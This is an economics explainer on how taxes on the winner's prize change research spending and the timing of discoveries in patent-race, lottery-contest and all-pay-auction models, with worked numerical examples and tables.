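# Taxing the Winner's Prize in Models of Patent Races and Research Contests

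## What a research race is and what it means to tax the prize

In economics, a research race is a competition in which several firms spend money pursuing one discovery and the winner takes most of the reward. The standard case is the patent race, in which two or more firms pursue the same goal, such as a new product or process, and the first to reach it gets the patent (IPdigIT, *Patent races pros and cons 2*, 2014). Economists use much the same mathematics to model lawsuits, lobbying, election campaigns and grant competitions, which they group together as contests.

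Governments tax the rewards of research. As one might expect, a tax on the winner often makes all firms spend less and delays the discovery. Whether and how much it does so depends on which costs the tax lets firms deduct, whether firms can stay out of the race, and what decides who wins.

### One firm, then two

A single firm with no competitors can win a prize V, the pre-tax present value of the discovery. It spends x on research and succeeds with probability p(x), so its expected profit is p(x)V − x. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and p(x) = x/(x + 25), with x in millions of dollars. Spending $25 million then gives a 50% chance of success and spending $75 million gives a 75% chance, so returns diminish, as they usually do in research.

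The firm keeps spending until one more dollar of research adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when p′(x)V = 1, where p′(x) is the added chance of success per extra dollar of research. With these numbers, the firm spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25.

A gross prize tax takes a share t of the prize and allows no deduction for research costs, so the winner keeps (1−t)V. The firm's condition becomes p′(x)(1−t)V = 1. A dollar of research still costs the firm a dollar and adds as much to its chance of winning as before, but the prize is smaller. At a rate of 36 percent, the prize falls from 100 million to 64 million, and the firm cuts its spending from 25 million to 15 million. The 10 million it cuts would have raised its chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, which was worth 12.5 million before the tax but is worth only 8 million after it.

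Suppose the firm now has a rival, one of the two is certain to win, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Against a rival that spends 25, a firm that spends x wins with probability x/(x + 25). This is the same formula as before, so its best reply is again 25. The same is true for the rival, so when both spend 25, neither can do better by changing its own spending alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, the solution that Corchón applies to contests of every kind in *The theory of contests*.

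Both firms would be better off if neither spent anything. Each would then have an even chance of winning 100, for an expected payoff of 50 instead of the 25 it gets now. But spending nothing is not an equilibrium, because if one firm did so, the other could win for certain by spending a single dollar.

The firms adjust to each other in the same way when the prize is taxed. With the prize cut to 64, a firm would do best to spend 15 if its rival still spent 25. But the rival faces the tax too, so both end up spending 16.

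The lone firm's extra effort made a discovery more likely. When two firms compete and one of them is sure to make the discovery, an extra million spent by one firm raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent and lowers the other's by the same amount, so society gains nothing from the spending. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a firm's gain from effort that is only a rival's loss. In real research, extra effort both brings the discovery closer and makes a rival less likely to win it, and only the first effect benefits the public.

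### How competition uses up the prize

In the two-firm case, the firms together spend 50 competing for a prize of 100, or half its value. Economists call this share the rate of rent dissipation, where "rent" means a return above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. Dickson notes that it has been central to the study of contests since Gordon Tullock's first formal analysis in 1980.

The share of the prize that firms spend rises with the number of contestants. In Corchón's solution for n identical firms, where each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, every firm spends (n−1)V/n² and expects a profit of V/n². If the prize V is 100, two firms spend 25 each, for a total of 50. Five firms spend only 16 each, because a crowded field makes each firm's effort less effective, but their total is 80. As more firms enter, the total approaches the whole prize.

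Under free entry, firms join the race until one more could not expect a profit. Corchón supposes that a contestant must give up some other activity with a known return. If that return is 4 million, five firms enter. Each expects to gain 100/25 = 4 million from the race, just enough to keep it there, while a sixth firm would lower each firm's expected gain to below 3 million. The five firms spend 80 million on research and forgo another 20 million elsewhere, which together equal the value of the prize.

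Whether that is a waste depends on what the spending produces. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight over a monopoly right, from contests that produce something useful, such as research. A planner who cares about welfare would stop the first kind and might well subsidize the second.

### Barzel's argument that discoveries can come too early

Competitors can also use up a prize by innovating too early. Yoram Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, showed this in a model without chance, where the cost of an innovation stays constant while demand for it grows. A firm that alone controlled the idea would earn interest on its money until the market was large enough. Without such control, as Abramowicz (2005) retells the argument in *Patent Auctions*, some firm innovates as soon as the project's net present value just exceeds zero, because a firm that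 waited for more would lose the idea to a rival. Edmund Kitch, whose theory of patents grew out of Barzel's essay, took from it the comparison with fisheries and oil pools, which people deplete too fast when whoever takes the resource first owns it.

In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock adapted Barzel's numbers to farmland. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year on an eastern farm. On an empty western plot, what they could earn rises by 10 a year and reaches 200 in year t. The best plan is to move in year t. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the earnings above 200 from then on are worth 1,100 as of year t.

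If the first occupant owns the plot forever, though, some farmer will accept a loss of 10 by moving a year early to secure that surplus. Another will move two years early, losing 20 in the first year and 10 in the second. This continues until the losses, with interest, reach 1,100 and use up the whole surplus, which happens when the farmer moves ten years early, to land that yields 100.

Haddock then considers a tax on the surplus after year t. If the treasury took all of it, nobody would have a reason to move before that year. If it took half and gave no relief for the early losses, the farmer would bear losses of at most 550 and, in whole years, would move seven years early instead of ten. But if the farmer could also recover half of the losses, both sides of the calculation would halve and the farmer would still move ten years early. So even in this simple example, the outcome depends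 on how the tax treats losses as well as on its rate.

Haddock is skeptical of the idea. The treasury would need detailed information to set the rates, and because it could not easily tell a region's growth from a farmer's own improvements, it would end up taxing the improvements too. The problem is more serious when nobody yet knows that the land exists. If a fifteenth-century monarch had promised to tax all newly found lands until they were no better than the old ones, few subjects would have gone looking. The prize for known land only determines who gets it, but in research the prize also gives people a reason to search, so a tax that discourages a premature rush also discourages the search.

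Barzel's conclusion assumes that the innovator captures the full social benefit of the innovation, an assumption he called "quite strong". Usually some of the benefit goes to customers, imitators and later inventors. This encourages innovating too late, and Barzel accepted that the net effect of the two forces was indeterminate. Abramowicz thinks the evidence on such spillovers is strong enough to treat delay as harmful in general. Nelson, Gurrea and colleagues (2002), in *The Economics of Innovation*, a survey for the American Bar Association, likewise note that there may be too little research even where patent races exist.

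Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, raises a different objection. Patents expire, so when firms race to obtain one earlier, it also expires earlier, which benefits the public. An early date therefore doesn't prove that a race was wasteful, though this argument doesn't apply to the farmer who moves to poor land ten years too soon.

### What decides the winner

In Barzel's model, the innovator knows exactly what a given amount of spending will achieve and when. Later models drop this assumption and fall into three families, according to what decides the winner.

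In one family of models, the discovery date is random. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) has each firm commit its spending at the start and receive a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it has not done so yet. The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize. Suppose one firm has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and another has 0.3. The faster firm will be first three times out of four, because a firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate. The combined rate of 0.4 a year also implies an average wait of two and a half years. Effort in these models brings the discovery date forward as well as improving a firm's odds, and Loury could ask whether competing firms spend too much in total.

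In a lottery contest, a type of model based on Tullock's 1980 paper, a firm's chance of winning rises with its share of total effort. The two-firm example above is a lottery contest that works like a raffle, where a firm that buys half the tickets wins half the time. Tullock's general formula raises each firm's effort to a power before taking shares. A power of one gives the plain raffle, while a power of zero makes the winner random regardless of effort. These models leave out time, but they are related to Loury's. Baye and Hoppe, in 2003 work that Corchón cites, derived some contests of this form from models of patent races and innovation tournaments.

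In the remaining family, the all-pay auction, chance plays no part once the firms have chosen their effort. The firm with the highest effort wins for certain and every firm bears its own cost, so a firm that spends 50 against a rival's 51 loses both the prize and the 50. Münster (2006), in *Contests with Investment*, describes it as a widely used model of people spending resources to win a prize. Konrad (2007), in *Strategy In Contests*, treats it as one of the basic types of contest, along with Tullock contests and contests in which random noise is added to each contestant's effort.

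A search for a drug, where the breakthrough might come in any year, resembles Loury's race. A design competition judged by a jury with its own tastes is closer to the raffle, and a contest judged by exact measurement is closer to the all-pay auction. The choice of model matters for tax because it determines how much a little extra effort is worth, and a tax on the prize works by changing that value.

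### What the tax falls on

The table shows three possible meanings of "taxing the winner", with the winner's and the loser's final position under each. The figures continue the earlier example, with a prize of 100, research costs of 25 for each firm and a tax rate of 36 percent.

| Tax | The winner ends with | A loser ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Gross prize tax | (1−t)V − x = 39 | −x = −25 |
| Winner's profit tax | (1−t)(V − x) = 48 | −x = −25 |
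| Refundable profit tax | (1−t)(V − x) = 48 | −(1−t)x = −16 |

A levy on patent royalties with no deduction for research costs is a gross prize tax. The winner's profit tax lets the winner deduct its research cost but gives losers nothing. A start-up with a single project is in roughly this position, because if the project fails, the company has no income from which to deduct the loss. Under the refundable profit tax, the government repays losers the share t of their costs, so every gain and loss shrinks in the same proportion. The effect is nearly the same for a large company that deducts the cost of a failed project from the profits of its other business.

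One statute can tax two rivals in the same race on different bases. The base can matter as much as the rate, because it determines whether the tax reduces only the return to effort or also the cost of effort.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Less research" is ambiguous in the same way. A tax can change effort per firm, the number of firms, total spending and the expected date of the discovery, and these need not move together. In the untaxed example, going from two firms to five cut effort per firm from 25 to 16 but raised total spending from 50 to 80.

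Total spending can also rise without bringing the discovery sooner. If n firms each have a hazard rate h, the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(nh). At a rate of 0.1 a year, two firms take five years on average, and five firms take two. But if each firm spends its first few million building the same kind of laboratory, before it has much chance of a discovery, then five small efforts may cost more than two large ones and bring the discovery no sooner. A tax that drove out three of the five would then save a lot of money with little delay. If even a small team has a fair chance of stumbling on the answer, the same tax could delay the discovery by years.

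## Races in which the discovery date is random

To predict how long a tax will delay a discovery, a model has to link spending to time. In Loury's race, each of n identical firms spends x once, at the start, which gives it a constant hazard rate h(x). A firm with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year has a 9.5 percent chance of making the discovery within one year and a 63 percent chance within ten. A firm that spends nothing has no chance. Returns to spending may increase at first, but they diminish beyond some level. The number of firms is assumed fixed for now, so a tax can change how much they spend but not whether they take part.

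A constant hazard rate means that past work does not affect a firm's chance of discovery. A firm that has searched for five years without success has the same chance of success next year as a newcomer with the same hazard rate. Doraszelski (2003) traces this to the exponential distribution, which many models of research races use for the date of discovery. This distribution keeps the mathematics simple, because nothing changes until a firm wins. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead.

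### What a firm expects to earn

Let H be the sum of all the firms' hazard rates and r the interest rate. The chance that nobody has made the discovery by date s is e^(−Hs). In the next short interval ds, firm i makes it with probability h(x_i)ds, and a prize that arrives at date s is worth Ve^(−rs) today. Adding this up over all dates and subtracting the firm's spending gives its expected profit:

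V h(x_i)/(r + H) − x_i

(Loury writes the prize as a yearly income, so his V divided by r is the V used here.) If r is zero, the fraction is the firm's chance of being first. A positive r lowers the fraction as much as one more rival with a hazard rate of r would. For the slower firm in the earlier example, with a hazard rate of 0.1 against 0.3, the chance to win 100 million is worth 25 million at an interest rate of zero, but only 20 million at 10 percent, because the firm has to wait for its money.

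Now add a gross prize tax at rate t. Since the firms are identical, they all end up with the same x and the same h, and the condition that the last dollar of research earns just one dollar becomes:

(1−t)V · h′(x) · (r + (n−1)h)/(r + nh)² = 1

Here h′(x) is the extra hazard rate that a dollar buys. The fraction is how much extra hazard raises the firm's discounted chance of winning, given what its rivals do.

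Where returns diminish, h′(x) falls as spending rises. The fraction falls too, since its derivative with respect to h, −[(n+1)r + n(n−1)h]/(r + nh)³, is negative. A tax pushes the left side below one, and only lower spending can bring it back to one. So every firm spends less, h falls, and the expected wait, 1/(nh), gets longer. An equilibrium can also lie slightly inside the range of increasing returns, in which case the argument also needs a stability condition to rule out cases where a small change by one firm sets off ever larger reactions by the others.

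### Why the delay is smaller than the cut in spending

The condition gives a simple answer if the hazard rate rises with the square root of spending and the interest rate is close to zero. Since h′(x) is then h/(2x), the left side becomes (1−t)V(n−1)/(2n²x), and each firm spends

x = (1−t)V(n−1)/(2n²)

To put this in years, let h(x) = 0.04√x, with x in millions of dollars. The 0.04 speeds up all the firms equally, so it affects how long the race lasts but does not appear in the formula for x.

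Two firms that compete for a prize of 100 million spend 12.5 million each. That is half of what they spent in the raffle, because doubling a firm's spending now raises its hazard rate by only 41 percent, whereas in the raffle it doubled the firm's number of tickets. Each firm has a hazard rate of 0.141 a year, so the discovery takes three and a half years on average.

A 50 percent tax halves each firm's spending, to 6.25 million, but lowers its hazard rate only to 0.1, because the firms cut the spending that did the least to speed up discovery. The average wait grows to five years, 41 percent longer than without the tax. At the 36 percent rate of the earlier examples, the wait would be 25 percent longer.

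How strongly returns diminish therefore matters a great deal. Suppose more generally that h(x) = kx^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. The exponent a has a direct meaning: 1 percent more spending raises the hazard rate by about a percent. With interest still close to zero, each firm spends a(1−t)V(n−1)/n². Its spending is always proportional to what the winner keeps, and the tax multiplies the expected wait by

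(1−t)^(−a)

If a is 0.25, so that money does little to speed up the work, a 50 percent tax makes the wait for the discovery 19 percent longer. If a is 0.75, the wait is 68 percent longer. An 80 percent tax makes the wait 1.5 times as long when a is 0.25 and 3.3 times as long when a is 0.75. The size of the prize and the number of firms affect how long the race takes, but not the proportion by which a given tax lengthens it.

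Interest changes this somewhat. The table shows the same two-firm race with h(x) = 0.04√x and a prize of 100 million, solved at three interest rates.

| Interest rate | Spending per firm, no tax | Spending per firm, 50% tax | Average wait, no tax | Average wait, 50% tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 12.5 million | 6.3 million | 3.5 years | 5.0 years | 41% |
| 10% | 11.6 million | 5.5 million | 3.7 years | 5.3 years | 45% |
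| 30% | 8.6 million | 3.5 million | 4.3 years | 6.7 years | 57% |

The tax takes half the prize. If the interest rate is positive, it also lowers the present value of the other half, because it slows research and the winner waits longer to be paid. Firms therefore cut research further. The extra delay is small at an interest rate of 10 percent but substantial at 30 percent, which is a plausible rate for investors in a young company.

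### Spending that stops when somebody wins

If a rival makes the discovery the day after the race begins, a firm in Loury's model has still spent its whole budget. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed this assumption. Their firms pay x per year and stop paying when anyone wins. A firm may also have to pay a fixed sum at the start, but this sum buys no speed and so matters only for whether the firm takes part. Leaving it out, and taxing the prize as before, firm i expects to earn

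[(1−t)V h(x_i) − x_i]/(r + H)

Yearly spending now has the same denominator as the prize, because a faster race also brings the bills to an end sooner.

This small change reverses one of the original model's main results. When the number of firms in the one-payment race rises from two to five, each firm cuts its spending from 12.5 million to 8 million. The discovery still comes sooner, after 1.8 years instead of 3.5, because total spending rises from 25 million to 40 million. In Lee and Wilde's race, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, so the discovery comes sooner for both reasons. (The conclusions that firms spend too much and that too many of them enter survive the change.)

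Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the reversal to a new rival's effect on a firm's costs. If the firm pays everything at the start, a new rival makes it less likely to win without changing its costs, so research becomes a worse investment. If the firm can stop spending when somebody wins, a new rival also lowers its expected costs, because the race will probably be shorter.

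That explains why the firm need not cut back, but not quite why it spends more, which depends on what it gains by winning today. This gain is the prize minus the value of the firm's place in the race, which it gives up by winning. That place is worth something because the firm might otherwise win later. Doraszelski (2008) writes the firm's problem this way in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, and in his numerical example each firm's hazard rate is proportional to this gain.

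His example has two firms, an interest rate of 5 percent and an average wait of three years. With the prize scaled up to 100 million, each firm spends about 6 million a year and a place in the race is worth about 28 million, so winning today gains a firm 72 million. With five firms, a place is worth only 10.5 million, because any of four rivals may end the race at any moment. Winning today then gains a firm 89.5 million, so each firm raises its spending to 9.2 million a year, and the average wait falls to just under one year.

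A tax on the prize lowers spending by reducing the gain from winning today, which is the after-tax prize minus the value of a place in the race. In the two-firm race, a 50 percent tax cuts the prize from 100 million to 50 million and the value of a place in the race from 28 million to 12 million, so the gain drops from 72 million to 38 million. Each firm cuts its spending from 6 million to 1.7 million a year, and the average wait for the discovery grows from 3 years to 5.7.

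That is a delay of 90 percent. The hazard rate in this example also rises with the square root of spending, yet the same tax delayed the discovery by only 41 to 45 percent at ordinary interest rates when firms paid once. For h(x) = kx^a and interest near zero, Lee and Wilde's condition for the best level of spending, with all firms alike, becomes

(1−t)V h′(x) = (n−a)/(n−1)

The right side does not depend on the tax, so h′(x) has to rise by the factor 1/(1−t). Since h′(x) is proportional to x^(a−1), yearly spending falls in proportion to (1−t)^(1/(1−a)), and the expected wait is multiplied by

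(1−t)^(−a/(1−a))

The table compares the two formulas for a 50 percent tax.

| Exponent a | Wait when firms pay once | Wait when firms pay until somebody wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times as long | 1.26 times as long |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times as long | 8 times as long |

The gap arises because the length of the race affects a firm's total spending only if the firm pays by the year. Under either arrangement, a 50 percent tax halves the total that each firm expects to spend. A firm that pays once therefore halves its payment. For a firm that pays by the year, the total is yearly spending times the length of the race. Lower spending makes the race last longer, so yearly spending has to fall by more than half to halve the total. With a at 0.5, yearly spending falls by three quarters and the race lasts twice as long. With a at 0.75, yearly spending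 falls by fifteen sixteenths.

The last row of the table probably describes few real projects. When a is close to 1, a firm can buy speed at a nearly constant price, so a modest fall in the prize can make it give up almost all of its research. A crowded laboratory or a shortage of good scientists would make each increase in speed more expensive than the last.

Interest lengthens the delay in Loury's race but shortens it in Doraszelski's example, where a rate of 5 percent reduces the delay from 100 percent to 90. In both models, interest acts like a rival that the tax cannot slow down. Such a rival discourages firms that must pay everything at the start but encourages firms that pay by the year.

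The effect of a tax announced in the middle of a race also depends on when firms pay for their research. Firms that paid at the start have no spending left to cut, so the government collects the tax without delaying the discovery, though firms would presumably expect the same treatment in the next race. Firms that pay by the year slow down at once, and by as much as if they had known about the tax from the beginning, because their past work does not affect their current chance of making the discovery.

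Reinganum prefers to assume that firms pay yearly, arguing that real firms can and would stop spending once a rival has the patent. That seems right for salaries and rented equipment but less convincing for a purpose-built plant that nobody else wants to buy, and many projects need both kinds of spending. Where firms can stop, the simple (1−t)^(−a) rule understates the delay.

Both models treat a firm as a single project, so we cannot tell from either model how the number of firms affects research. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe a market in which neither the number of projects nor the effort put into each depends on the number of firms. In such a market, one could infer little about the pace of research from the number of firms.

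### When firms can change pace and losers can copy

In the models so far, each firm picks one level of spending and keeps to it. Reinganum lets firms vary their pace over time, up to a fixed date at which they abandon the project. Firms accumulate knowledge, and each new piece is as likely as the last to bring success. The cost of learning rises with the square of the pace, which is equivalent to the square-root rule.

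In the equilibrium of Reinganum's model, firms work faster as the final date approaches. Doraszelski attributes this to the final date and to the fact that the model discounts the costs of research but not the rewards. Without these two features, the firms would keep a constant pace, as they do in Lee and Wilde's race. Reinganum finds, as Lee and Wilde do, that each firm works harder when it has more rivals, as long as the patent gives full protection.

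Firms research faster at every date when the winner's reward is larger, so a tax on that reward slows them down throughout. In equilibrium, a firm's pace is proportional to the prize both long before the final date and at that date, so a 50 percent tax halves the pace at those times. In between, the tax reduces it by slightly less, but never by less than about 45 percent. Letting firms adjust their pace therefore makes little difference to the effect of the tax.

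Reinganum finds that when losers can copy the discovery, a larger reward for imitators slows research, because losing the race then hurts a firm less. This matters here because a tax on patent income may not apply to imitators' profits.

Suppose the loser can copy the winner's product and earn 40 million, while the winner still earns 100 million. The firms are then in less of a hurry, and Doraszelski's equations give an average wait of 4.1 years instead of 3. A 50 percent tax on both rewards lengthens the wait to 7.3 years. Taxing only the winner's reward at that rate raises less money but lengthens the wait to 9.3 years. The firms have little reason to be first, because the winner keeps 50 million and the imitator still earns 40 million.

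### A race with no luck in it

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published two papers on research competition in 1980. In both, as Reinganum notes, they use a model of Loury's type to work out how many firms end up competing. *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* appeared in the *Economic Journal*. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* compares the speed of research, the number of independent laboratories and how much risk firms take.

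In this model, competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, but competition in the market for existing products lowers it compared with a monopoly. If the number of firms in the research race is fixed, a tax on the prize has the same effect as in Loury's model.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also considered a race without uncertainty, in which a firm that spends x makes the discovery at a known date T(x), and more spending brings that date forward. The firm that spends the most is certain to win. Any other firm would lose everything it spent, so only one firm does any research.

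It still cannot relax, because others could join. If it planned to spend so little that it would make a profit, an outsider could spend slightly more, finish slightly earlier and take the prize. The firm is safe only when it spends the full discounted value of what it will win:

x = (1−t)V e^(−rT(x))

In this case, the prize supports only one laboratory, but the threat of rivals still reduces that laboratory's profit to zero. Barzel's innovator, who goes ahead as soon as a project's net present value exceeds zero, is in much the same position.

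With a prize of 100 million, an interest rate of 10 percent and a discovery date of 25/√x years, where x is the firm's spending in millions, an untaxed firm spends 74.9 million and makes the discovery after 2.9 years. With a 50 percent tax, it spends 32.2 million and takes 4.4 years, a delay of 53 percent. If interest were close to zero, the tax would cut its spending from 100 million to 50 million and the delay would be 41 percent, as in the random race with the same square root. More generally, with interest close to zero and T(x) proportional to x^(−a), a tax at rate t again multiplies the time to discovery by (1−t)^(−a).

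The two firms in the random races made a profit, and the tax took part of it. Here the firm makes no profit with or without the tax, so the treasury's receipts, which have a present value of 32.2 million, come entirely out of what the firm would have spent on research.

The tax reduces the prize's value on the day the race begins from 74.9 million to 64.4 million, half of which goes to the treasury and half of which covers the firm's costs. The later discovery date therefore loses 10.5 million of the prize's value, while research spending falls by 42.7 million. That looks like a good bargain, but only if the prize measures the full value of an earlier discovery. It may leave out what customers lose by waiting for a new drug.

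The zero-profit result also depends on outsiders being able to see what the firm is doing and respond in time. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* finds that, under certain conditions, an existing monopolist will move first and preempt its potential competitors, which lets the monopoly survive. If no outsider could respond, the lone firm would cut its spending and keep a profit. If several firms had to choose their budgets at the same time, the race would be an all-pay auction. Each firm would have to keep its spending unpredictable, because a rival that guessed the amount could win by spending a dollar more.

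## Contests decided by effort, and taxes that fall on only one contestant

Lottery contests and all-pay auctions leave out time, which makes it easier to give each firm a different prize or tax bill. All the taxes in this section are gross prize taxes. When the firms are identical, such a tax lowers effort in both models, as it does in Loury's race. When the firms are unequal, taxing only the stronger one can increase their total spending.

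### The raffle and the patent race

Suppose a firm spends x in a raffle and its rivals together spend Y. Its expected profit after tax is (1−t)V·x/(x+Y) − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x+Y)², so the firm keeps spending until

(1−t)V · Y/(x+Y)² = 1

Identical firms all spend the same, so Y = (n−1)x and the condition becomes

x = (1−t)V(n−1)/n²

Without a tax, this is the same as Corchón's solution. A 36 percent tax lowers spending by 36 percent, whatever the number of firms. With five firms and a prize of 100 million, each firm's spending falls from 16 million to 10.2 million.

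Konrad's version allows for Tullock's exponent and multiplies the right side by it. Loury's race gave the same formula, with a in place of Tullock's exponent, when the hazard rate was kx^a and the interest rate was close to zero. The formulas match because a patent race and a lottery contest are the same game under certain conditions, as Baye and Hoppe (2003) proved in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

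*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) gives a short derivation for the plain raffle. If each firm's hazard rate is proportional to its spending, its chance of being first is its share of total spending. If the interest rate is also close to zero, the firm doesn't mind waiting for the prize, so its expected profit is the same as in a raffle.

Some innovation tournaments work the same way. Suppose firms pay for experiments, each experiment yields a design of random quality, and the best design wins. If all the experiments are equally promising, a firm that runs 30 of 100 experiments has a 30 percent chance of winning. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that if luck has a particular distribution, raffles, innovation contests and patent races all follow from one tournament model, in which a contestant's result is its effort plus luck.

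The equivalence applies to firms' spending but not to the public benefit from it. A tax that halves spending doubles the expected wait for the discovery in a patent race where the hazard rate is proportional to spending, but it delays no discovery if the prize is an existing monopoly right. The equivalence also requires firms to pay everything at the start, so it does not extend to Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms stop paying when one of them wins.

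### Why a uniform tax cuts effort in proportion

In a raffle, a firm's chance of winning depends only on its spending relative to the other firms', so if every firm cuts its spending by 36 percent, nobody's chance changes. A 36 percent tax shrinks the prize by the same proportion, so the firms face the original contest with every sum of money multiplied by 0.64. If no firm had a reason to change its spending before the tax, none has a reason to depart from 64 percent of that spending after it.

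This argument holds even if the firms are unequal or move one after another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that firms spend more in total when later firms can see what earlier ones have invested, and that five to ten firms moving in turn together spend almost the full value of the prize. A uniform tax would still cut each firm's spending by the tax rate. The argument fails where the absolute level of spending matters, as in Loury's race with a positive interest rate.

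### When the highest effort wins

In an all-pay auction, no pair of fixed budgets is an equilibrium. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 million and one plans to spend 40 million. The other can win by spending a dollar more. The first firm would then lose its 40 million, so it would do better to outspend its rival or spend nothing. The firms can keep outspending each other only until one reaches 100 million, when its rival does best to drop out. But a firm with no active rival needs to spend only a dollar, and if it spent that little, the rival would come back.

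The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, which means that each firm chooses its budget at random. With two equal firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and 100 million. Against such a rival, a firm that spends 30 million wins 30 percent of the time, which is worth 30 million on average, so it breaks even. The same is true of any other budget in this range, so the firm is willing to choose at random.

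Each firm spends 50 million on average, so their combined spending averages 100 million, the whole prize. In a particular contest, the total could be close to zero or close to 200 million. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that a contest among three or more equal firms has many equilibria. In some, a firm stays out part or all of the time, but in every one, expected total spending equals the prize and each firm expects a profit of zero.

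With a tax of 36 percent, no firm will spend more than 64 million, so each spends 32 million on average. Total spending falls by 36 million, the same amount the treasury collects. The tax also raises 36 million in the two-firm raffle, but research spending there falls by only 18 million. The other 18 million comes from the firms' profits, which in the all-pay auction are zero even without the tax.

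If the firm that spends the most finishes first, as in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's race without luck, only the winner's spending determines the date of the discovery. With two equal firms, the winner spends two thirds of the prize on average. With three equal firms that all behave alike, it spends three fifths on average, because each firm spends less when it has more rivals. A third firm therefore delays the discovery without changing total spending. *Innovative Activity with Sunk Cost* (Kaplan, Luski and Wettstein, 2003) studies a more general race in which the reward can change over time, and also finds that identical firms innovate later when there are more of them or when the reward is smaller.

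### One strong firm and one weak firm

Suppose the prize is worth 100 million to one firm and only 60 million to the other, perhaps because the first has a better sales network. Baye and colleagues point out that such a gap can also represent a difference in ability, because a firm that has to work harder for the same progress behaves as if the prize were smaller.

The weaker firm will never spend more than 60 million. The stronger firm can therefore secure a profit of 40 million by spending just over 60 million, and in equilibrium it expects to earn 40 million. It chooses any amount between zero and 60 million with equal likelihood, spending 30 million on average. The weaker firm spends nothing 40 percent of the time and otherwise chooses the same way, so it spends 18 million on average and expects no profit.

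To check this, suppose the stronger firm spends 20 million. It wins whenever its rival stays out, which happens 40 percent of the time, and whenever its rival takes part but spends less than 20 million, which happens another 20 percent of the time. A 60 percent chance of winning 100 million, minus 20 million in costs, leaves 40 million. With v₁ for the stronger firm's prize and v₂ for the weaker firm's, expected total spending is

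(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁) = 30 × 1.6 = 48

Two firms that both valued the prize at 60 million would spend 60 million in total. If one of them valued it more, total spending would fall, because the stronger firm would discourage its rival.

A 40 percent tax on both firms reduces their prizes to 60 million and 36 million. Total spending falls by 40 percent, from 48 million to 28.8 million. But if the tax applies only to the stronger firm, the prize is worth 60 million to each firm, and total spending rises to 60 million.

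The taxed firm spends 30 million on average before and after the tax. The extra 12 million comes from the weaker firm, which used to stay out part of the time but now always competes, because the tax has removed the advantage that secured its rival a profit. If the tax applies only to the weaker firm, total spending falls to 24.5 million, even less than when both firms pay it. Extending that tax to the stronger firm would therefore increase total spending.

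The table shows how the result depends on the rate and on the type of contest, with spending in millions.

| Tax on the stronger firm only | Total spending, all-pay auction | Winner's average spending, all-pay auction | Total spending, raffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 37.5 | 34.3 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 31.9 | 27.3 |
| 60% | 33.3 | 24.4 | 24.0 |

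Above 40 percent, the taxed firm has less to win than its rival, so the contest becomes uneven again. Above about 48 percent, the firms spend less than they would without the tax. To know whether a tax would raise or lower total spending, a government would need a fairly good idea of how far ahead the stronger firm is.

In the raffle, taxing the stronger firm lowers total spending at every rate. *Discrimination in Contests*, a survey by Mealem and Nitzan, gives total spending by two unequal firms as v₁v₂/(v₁+v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are their prizes, and this falls whenever either prize falls. At a rate of 40 percent, the stronger firm cuts its spending from 23.4 million to 15 million, while the weaker one raises its spending only from 14.1 million to 15 million. A weak firm always has some chance in a raffle, so it was less discouraged before the tax.

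A tax on the stronger firm can lower total spending even in a contest that rewards effort more strongly than a raffle does. With Tullock's exponent at 1.4, the 40 percent tax lowers total spending from 49.4 million to 42 million. Above an exponent of 2, however, the contest has an equilibrium equivalent to that of the all-pay auction, a result of Alcalde and Dahm that Mealem and Nitzan cite in *Differential Prize Taxation and Structural Discrimination in Contests* (2012). In that equilibrium, the tax again raises total spending, from 48 million to 60 million. This happens even with an exponent just above 2, where a firm that spends 10 percent more than its rival wins only about 55 percent of the time. In a search with diminishing returns to spending, which corresponds to an exponent below 1, the same tax lowers total spending.

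The discovery also comes sooner by less than the increase in total spending suggests. In the all-pay auction, the 40 percent tax adds 12 million to total spending but only 4 million to the winner's average spending, and the other 8 million goes into the losing project. The weaker firm, which can make less use of the prize, also wins half the time instead of 30 percent, so the prize's average value to the winner, before tax, falls from 88 million to 80 million.

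A second weak firm would change these figures only a little. Baye and colleagues show that when one strong firm faces several equal but weaker ones, total spending depends on which equilibrium the firms play, and is highest when only one of the weaker firms is active. If two firms value the prize at 60 million and one values it at 100 million, total spending ranges from 46.4 million to 48 million. A 40 percent tax on the strong firm alone raises total spending to 60 million in every equilibrium.

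### Thresholds and borders

A tax can fall on only the stronger firm even if the same rule applies to both. Suppose the government takes half of the amount by which any prize exceeds 60 million. The weaker firm owes nothing, while the stronger one pays 20 million if it wins and keeps 80 million. This has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on the stronger firm alone, so total spending in the all-pay auction rises from 48 million to 52.5 million.

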